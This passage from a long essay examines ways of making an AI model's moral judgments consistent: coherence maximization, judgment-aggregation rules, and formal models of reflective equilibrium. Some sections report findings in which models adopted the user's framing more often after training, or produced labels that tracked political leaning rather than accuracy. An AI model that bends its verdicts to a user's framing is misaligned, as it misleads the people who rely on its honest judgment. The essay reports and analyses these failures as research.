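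Some of the errors may not have been moral errors. Some statements were about the rights people should have, and others were about the rights they do have. A model that says people from North Korea don't have the right to leave their country may be describing the law there, but the test counts this as bias. The models made fewer errors when the statements used "should".

No published study appears to have trained a model directly on logical consistency among moral judgments and then checked whether the model kept the intended judgments. The best available guide to what would happen is a theory of why methods like ICM work.

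### Coherence as regularization

In statistics, regularization means penalizing complicated solutions so that a model does not just memorize its training data. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that methods like ICM are forms of regularization. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them together. To find that probability, they multiply the probability of the first answer by that of the second given the first, and so on.

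In their example, there is a 30% chance that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise they use it on neither, and each of the four remaining pairs of sauces has a 17.5% chance. Asked only about burgers, the model would favour mustard (35%) over mayonnaise (30%), and asked only about fries, it would favour ketchup over mayonnaise by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so maximizing coherence replaces both separate answers with mayonnaise, even though mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries do not contradict each other. Training for coherence can therefore change judgments that were already consistent.

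A set of answers with a probability of 1 in 2^k takes about k bits to write down in a code based on the model, so the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues prove that short descriptions generalize better. Suppose we know the correct answers to N questions chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

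√((2k + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 1,000 known answers and δ at 5%, a set that takes 10 bits to describe has a margin of about 11 percentage points. For a set that takes 1,000 bits, the margin is more than 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when description length is measured with the probability distribution closest to the one that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available because it has learned from the largest sample. They acknowledge that the guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy in unlikely bad cases, and that another form of regularization might do better in typical ones. They have not compared the alternatives experimentally.

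The theorem also assumes some correct answers to learn from, and ICM uses none. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that maximizing coherence alone can work as well under certain conditions, because the pretrained model already reflects the data it learned from.

Accuracy here means agreement with whatever process generated the answers. Pretraining text is a reasonable guide to factual questions because much of it is true, but on values it reflects what many people with different outlooks have written. A repair that follows the model's probabilities will therefore tend towards common combinations of views, whether or not the developer wants them.

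Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers who care about values could measure coherence with a model that has already had alignment training. But they warn that if the model's values are even slightly off, maximizing coherence could have an arbitrarily large effect on alignment. A developer would need a model already close to the intended values, and would have to stop optimizing before the process exploited the remaining difference.

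They also reply to the objection that a false ideology can be perfectly coherent, arguing that such ideologies usually conflict with something else, as the defence of slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But someone can remove that contradiction just as completely by defending slavery and denying that the rights are universal. The reply depends on the model judging universal rights more plausible, given everything else it has learned.

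### The three raters' contradiction

The definition of coherence assumes that the order of the questions does not affect the joint probability, which is true for an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the order of examples does matter when fine-tuning in practice, and treat the assumption as an approximation. Even where the assumption holds, a search for coherent answers can depend on order.

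In the disclosure example, the majority accepted P (a right to the information) and Q (no serious harm) but rejected R (telling). ICM's check for contradictions would miss this conflict, because it compares labels only two at a time. Mutual predictability could still detect it if the model's predictions followed the rule that R holds exactly when P and Q both do.

Suppose a model is certain of the rule and assigns the made-up probabilities below to the four consistent sets of answers. Its most probable answer to each question, taken separately, is the same as the majority's. The last column is the product of the probabilities of the three answers, each calculated given the other two. This product ranks the sets in the same order as M.

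| Answers to P, Q, R | Joint probability | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 20% | 1.00 |
| yes, no, no | 40% | 0.89 |
| no, yes, no | 35% | 0.88 |
| no, no, no | 5% | 0.01 |

The repair with the highest joint probability is to conclude that telling would do serious harm, so the assistant stays silent. The repair with the highest mutual predictability is to tell, although the model gives that set of answers only a 20% chance. That set gets a perfect score because any two of its answers imply the third, and it would however improbable it was. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity when beliefs are supposed to support one another.

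ICM's search might not find the highest-scoring set. If it starts from the majority's answers, it changes the first label it revisits and then stops, because each answer is now the most probable one given the other two. List's procedure has the same three possible outcomes, but it changes the answer considered last.

Qiu and colleagues use a different search, which draws new answers at random according to their probabilities. They prove that it eventually samples sets of answers in proportion to a power of their joint probability, wherever it starts. The proof assumes that the search can reach any set from any other by changing one answer at a time. A strict rule prevents this, since moving from "yes, no, no" to "yes, yes, yes" requires changing two answers at once. If the model gave contradictions a small probability, the search could pass through them, though this might take a very long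 time. In a real dataset, many other labels would also influence these three, and might make one repair so clearly more probable that the starting point did not matter.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A model can also make its labels consistent by following a pattern that nobody asked for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with several label-free methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They included a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels claims using its own previous labels as examples, but they did not test ICM.

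One dataset contained public statements that could be sorted by either factual accuracy or political leaning. When prompted to label the statements by accuracy, almost all the methods, including ICM's relative, produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On another dataset, where the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods produced labels that tracked toxicity instead, although ICM's relative was an exception. A developer who checked only how well the labels fitted together might not notice that they tracked the wrong property.

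Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer. They wanted the methods to give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the opinions, but the scores were about as confident for both. This would be a particular problem for a repair rule that keeps the most confident label, because confidence would not distinguish a settled question from a disputed one.

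An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how much a model's answers can change when it revises them for coherence. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 questions from people in emotional difficulty, then had it rewrite each answer in light of the others over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the 4 emotional ones, so the more common style does not always prevail. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The experiment measured style rather than moral judgment, and the researchers say they chose the clearest of three setups.

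### Rewarding good arguments

A model can become more consistent in one respect without its judgments improving. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be met. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it judged better.

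The researchers rewarded the quality of the arguments, so any gain in the consistency of the model's verdicts was a by-product. They compared each pair of arguments in both orders and counted a reversal as a tie, which made the reward less sensitive to order but did not directly reward consistent verdicts. The table gives the results on separate tests. The last column shows the original model's results when its prompt included four chosen examples of good answers.

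| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifying the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the flips on ambiguous dilemmas, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before. That second measure is also partly a test of consistency, because it checks whether the model takes the narrator's side whichever party to the same conflict tells the story. When the model compared arguments written by people, training increased the share of pairs in which its preference reversed with the order of the arguments, from 29.9% to 38.5%.

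The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one in the prompt. If so, the user's framing works like the first proposition on a decision path, and the model fits its verdict to that framing. The four examples had a similar effect without any training. They produced the most stable verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing far more often and called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5.

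Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made its verdicts steadier without improving its moral judgment. The researchers ran each version only once, on a model much smaller than current leading systems. The rise in accepting the user's framing is also hard to measure precisely. When a larger Gemma model graded the replies, it also found an increase, but it put the original model's rate of accepting the framing at 54.3% rather than 5.2%. The drop in accuracy on fables does not depend on a model's grading, because each fable has a fixed correct answer.

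## Can judgments be made consistent without their order mattering?

In List's procedure, order matters because each new answer must be consistent with the answers already given. A rule can avoid this by comparing whole sets of answers and choosing the best consistent one. Order then makes no difference, but the result still depends on how the rule compares the sets and on which questions are on the agenda.

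### The closest consistent set

The best-known rule of this kind chooses the complete and consistent set of answers with the smallest total Hamming distance to the raters' answers, so the raters would have to change the fewest answers to match it. Endriss calls this the generalized Kemeny rule, after a method for combining rankings. If the majority answers are already consistent, the rule keeps them.

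The table shows the rule applied to the disclosure example, where R (telling) holds exactly when P (a right to the information) and Q (no serious harm) both hold.

| Answers to P, Q, R | Changes by rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule therefore doesn't break the earlier three-way tie. A related rule, minimax, minimizes the largest distance instead of the total, which is meant to be fair to the most dissatisfied rater. It also produces a tie, because the largest distance is 2 for each of the first three sets.

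Minimizing distance is more decisive in List's national service example, where a person finds each of five statements plausible but they cannot all be true. The person can restore consistency with one change, by giving up either the claim about freedom or the freedom rule. Rejecting national service takes at least two changes, because the person must also give up the claim about crime or the crime rule. Both of the closest consistent sets therefore include support for national service, whereas 28 of the 120 possible orders lead the person to reject it.

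The result also depends on whether distance is measured from the majority answers or from each individual's answers. The generalized Slater rule chooses the consistent set closest to the majority answers. In an example from Endriss, 21 judges all accept a conclusion that follows from any of three grounds. One judge accepts it because of a single fact, ten because of two other facts, and ten because of three further facts, so no fact has majority support. The Kemeny rule accepts the two facts because that requires the fewest changes to the judges' individual answers, 53 in total, compared with 54 for the three facts and 70 for the single fact. The Slater rule accepts the single fact, although 20 of the 21 judges reject it, because that changes only one majority answer.

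### Breaking ties with weights

A developer can break the raters' tie by giving some questions more weight. A disagreement on a question with a weight of 3 then adds 3 to the total.

| Weights for P, Q, R | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | no, no, no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | tie |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | tell |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | withhold, because of the harm |
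| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | withhold, because there is no right |

Each majority answer has one dissenter, so the rule overrides whichever answer has the lowest weight. List's procedure overrides the same answer if the agent settles that question last. Weights can therefore produce every outcome that reordering can produce here. The advantage of weights is that someone has to choose them openly, and a user cannot change them by asking the questions in a different order. On larger agendas, several minor judgments can also outweigh a major one, which cannot happen if the agent settles the major one first and never reconsiders it.

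The weights might reflect how confident the raters are or how much each judgment matters. A rater may be surer that telling the person will do no harm than that the person has a right to the information, yet consider the right more important. Weighting by confidence would then protect the judgment about harm, while weighting by importance would protect the one about the right. Choosing between these weightings is a value judgment. A model's own confidence would be a poor substitute for either, because it can depend on how the answers are labeled.

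Weighting the raters instead of the questions has a more drastic effect. If rater 2 counts 1.1 times as much as each of the others, the totals become 4.2, 4.0, 4.2 and 5.1, so a slight difference in weight is enough to make the result match rater 2's answers on all three questions.

### Choosing the questions

Suppose the developer adds the proposition "the assistant should not keep the information back", which means the same as R. The raters answer it as they answered R, so every disagreement about telling counts twice. The totals for the four sets, in the order of the table, become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the assistant should not tell. If the developer restates P and Q instead, the totals become 6, 7, 7 and 9, and the assistant should tell, even though nobody has changed their mind and no new information has come in.

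The same thing happens in Endriss's example, where the agenda lists the judges' shared conclusion twice in different words. If it appeared only once, the Slater rule would produce a tie between accepting the single fact and rejecting the conclusion that all 21 judges accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sensitivity a framing problem and an opportunity for whoever sets the agenda to manipulate the outcome.

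Duddy and Piggins proposed a distance that counts logically coherent changes. It removes the effect of restatements, because a proposition and its restatement can only change together. But questions that aren't restatements can still affect the result. Suppose the agenda in the earlier example also includes the two possible grounds for the right, either of which would be enough. Only rater 1 accepts that the person is a close relative of the patient, and only rater 2 accepts that the person has the patient's permission.

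Adding these two questions breaks the tie under the ordinary Hamming distance. Rater 3's answers have a total distance of 6, and every other consistent set has at least 7, so the verdict is that the assistant should withhold the information because the person has no right to it. Duddy and Piggins's distance favoured telling on the original agenda, but it now also favours rater 3's answers, with a total of 3 against at least 4 for any other consistent set. An agenda could reasonably include or omit the question of where the right comes from. A developer who wants to avoid order effects therefore has to settle on an agenda, preferably before seeing which verdict each version gives.

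Finding the closest set can also be slow. Three yes-or-no questions have only eight combinations of answers, but 30 have more than a billion. Endriss reports a proof that applying the Kemeny rule is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a method fast on every agenda would show that P equals NP. The premise-based procedure is fast when the premises are independent basic claims that determine every verdict. Another shortcut considers only the sets that raters gave and chooses the one closest to the rest, but it also produces a tie with these three raters.

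The computation needed to find the closest consistent set of judgments is less of a problem if the agenda splits into small groups of questions with no logical connection between them, because the developer can then solve each group separately. A search that improves one answer at a time may also reduce computation, but it can stop at a set that is not the closest. The starting point may then affect the result, as it can in internal coherence maximization.

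### Leaving questions open

Instead of breaking a tie, a developer could keep only what all the closest sets have in common. In the national service example, the person would accept national service, the claim about crime and the crime rule, and leave the two statements about freedom open. This method leaves much more open in the disclosure case, where the three tied sets share no answer to P, Q or R and have in common only that at least one of P and Q is true.

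A model that leaves a judgment open still has to act. If it has no view on whether to tell the person, and so doesn't tell them, the practical result is the same as if it had rejected R. The developer needs to choose a default for open judgments, and the wording of the questions can hide that choice.

Suppose a proposition counts as false unless all three raters accept it. At least one rater rejects each of P, Q and R, so all three count as false and the assistant stays silent. For these three propositions, the rule always gives consistent answers, in any order, because everyone accepts R exactly when everyone accepts both P and Q. But suppose the developer instead asks whether the person lacks a right, whether telling them would do serious harm, and whether the assistant should withhold the information. None of these has unanimous support either. If they all count as false, the person has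 a right, telling them would not do serious harm, and the assistant should tell them.

It is better to choose the default by its consequences. Telling someone a secret is hard to undo, but an assistant that stays silent can still tell them later, so silence is favoured if a delay would do little harm. Silence could do more harm than telling if the person needs a test result to decide on urgent treatment. The assistant might also ask for more information or pass the request to a human.

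Whichever default the developer chooses should govern only what the model does, not what it believes. A model trained to wait because the question is open can give the person the information once someone has settled the question, but one trained to believe that the person has no right to the information would have a reason to keep refusing.

### Reflective equilibrium

The methods so far keep the raters' answers fixed. Reflective equilibrium instead lets a person revise principles and particular judgments in light of each other. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and applied it to ethics.

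The person starts with their current judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whatever does not fit, going back and forth until the two agree. The starting judgments can be general or about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". Both principles and verdicts can therefore be revised, whichever came first.

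This description does not specify which judgment to revise when several would do. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, filled the gap with a formal model. A person has a set of commitments, which may contradict one another, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores them together on three measures from 0 to 1:

- Account is 1 − (d/n)², where n is the number of questions. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to d, and each implication of the theory that the person has not accepted adds 0.3.
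- Systematicity is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of statements they imply, including themselves. It favours theories that imply much from few principles.
- Faithfulness is 1 − (c/n)², where c is the number of original commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

In the main examples, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness. The person first adopts the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends because there are finitely many possible states and the person makes a change only if it raises the score.

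The process also usually reaches a state with the highest possible score. It did so in 95% of 500 runs with random starting commitments and in 88% of 500 runs that varied the weights. However, more than one state may have that score. In one example, a person accepts five statements, and each of two rival principles accounts for three of them and contradicts one of the others. The model chooses between the principles at random, and the end states it can reach contradict each other on two of the original statements.

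The five statements were consistent to begin with, which would have ruled out contradictory outcomes in List's procedure. Contradictory outcomes can still arise here because the person gives up some of the statements to get a simpler theory.

### The raters' answers in the model

To apply the model to the disclosure case, we take the majority answers as the starting commitments and treat the connecting rule as fixed. If any statement can serve as a principle, the theory with the best score is "the assistant should tell", because it implies both the right and the absence of serious harm. The person then accepts telling, which removes the contradiction, but the principle behind this result is only a verdict about a single case.

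If only statements about the right and the harm can be principles, three theories tie. Each implies answers to all three questions and reverses one of the majority's answers, so each scores 0.89 on both account and systematicity. With the weights above, the rest of the process reaches a different end state from each theory.

| Theory chosen in the first step | Final judgments |
|---|---|
| There is a right, and no serious harm | right, no serious harm, tell |
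| There is a right, but serious harm | serious harm, do not tell, no view on the right |
| There is no right, and no serious harm | no right, do not tell, no view on the harm |

In the last two rows, the person also gives up a judgment that caused no contradiction, because a theory with one principle scores better than a theory with two. The model breaks the tie among the three theories at random, unless the person already held one of them, in which case they keep it. The person's starting principles can therefore determine whether the assistant tells.

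The weights also determine whether the contradiction goes away. If faithfulness counts for more than account, the person keeps all three majority answers. Beisbart and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. They note that the critics' claim that reflective equilibrium is too conservative and the supporters' expectation that it will remove inconsistencies both depend on the weights.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four variants of the formal model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. The variants' behavior depended heavily on the weights and the number of statements, so they drew no general conclusion about which performs best. Other simulations suggest that people who start with different commitments usually reach different equilibria, although they agree somewhat more at the end than at the beginning.

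### One case at a time

In this model, the person considers every statement at each step. People more often encounter cases one at a time, as developers do when they revise an AI model's written principles after each disputed conversation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated this piecemeal process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

They give the example of someone who believes in maximizing average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. The conclusion seems wrong to this person, who can dismiss that intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or apply it more or less strictly. Two people with the same principle and intuitions may choose differently, and the choice can affect how they handle every later case.

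In the simulations, each agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but a community rarely converged on a few equilibria. Agents could diverge even when they shared much of their starting point and handled conflicts in similar ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to favour agreement, so they expect real people reflecting alone to agree no more than the agents did. They suggest that communities that do agree probably do so because their members talk to one another, which the simulated agents could not do.

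### When history is a good reason

Path dependence may sometimes be justified. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for staying close to one's original commitments: they have some credibility of their own, and someone who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. These reasons support letting the result depend on where a person starts, but not on a random choice or on which case came up first.

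We can test an appeal to history by asking whether the past event would still be a reason if someone stated it openly. If a hospital has promised patients that its assistant will share their results, and patients have relied on the promise, that is a reason to tell them. This reason can go on the agenda as its own proposition, so a rule applied to all the propositions at once can include it. But the fact that the question about harm came up last is no evidence that telling someone would be harmful.

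A better defence of path dependence is that it can break ties. If several sets of judgments are equally good, following an earlier choice is as fair as tossing a coin, and it makes the model predictable. Countries choose which side of the road to drive on in much the same way. But the raters' options tie only in the number of changed answers. They could still differ greatly in value, since one may cause serious harm and another may deny someone information they have a right to.

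Even for a real tie, the defence works only if the same history applies to everyone and nobody with a stake in the outcome controls it. A published order of priorities can meet both conditions, but the order of questions in a conversation fails them because the user controls it and two people with identical requests could get opposite answers.

Critics make a similar objection to Rawls's own theory of justice, in which people choose principles in stages, with different information at each stage. They argue that such a procedure is path-dependent, and that the people it is supposed to represent may not be able to see the result as a coherent choice.

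Even under a rule that ignores the order of questions, the result can depend on whether new information is applied before or after the raters' answers are combined. Suppose the developer has broken the raters' tie in favour of telling, and a court then rules that a person has a right to such information exactly when sharing it would do no serious harm. The combined answers "yes, yes, yes" fit the ruling, so the developer doesn't need to change them. But suppose the raters first revise their own answers with as few changes as possible. Rater 2 gives up the claim that the person has a right to the information, and rater 3 gives up the claim that telling is harmless, so both now answer "no, no, no". The raters then vote two to one against telling.

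The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent work by Dietrich and List on when these two routes agree, including a proof that no method can guarantee agreement while meeting certain other conditions. Which route is better depends on whose judgments the model is meant to reflect. If the developer wants the model to follow what the raters think now, the raters have to answer again after the ruling, even though their combined earlier answers were already consistent with the ruling.
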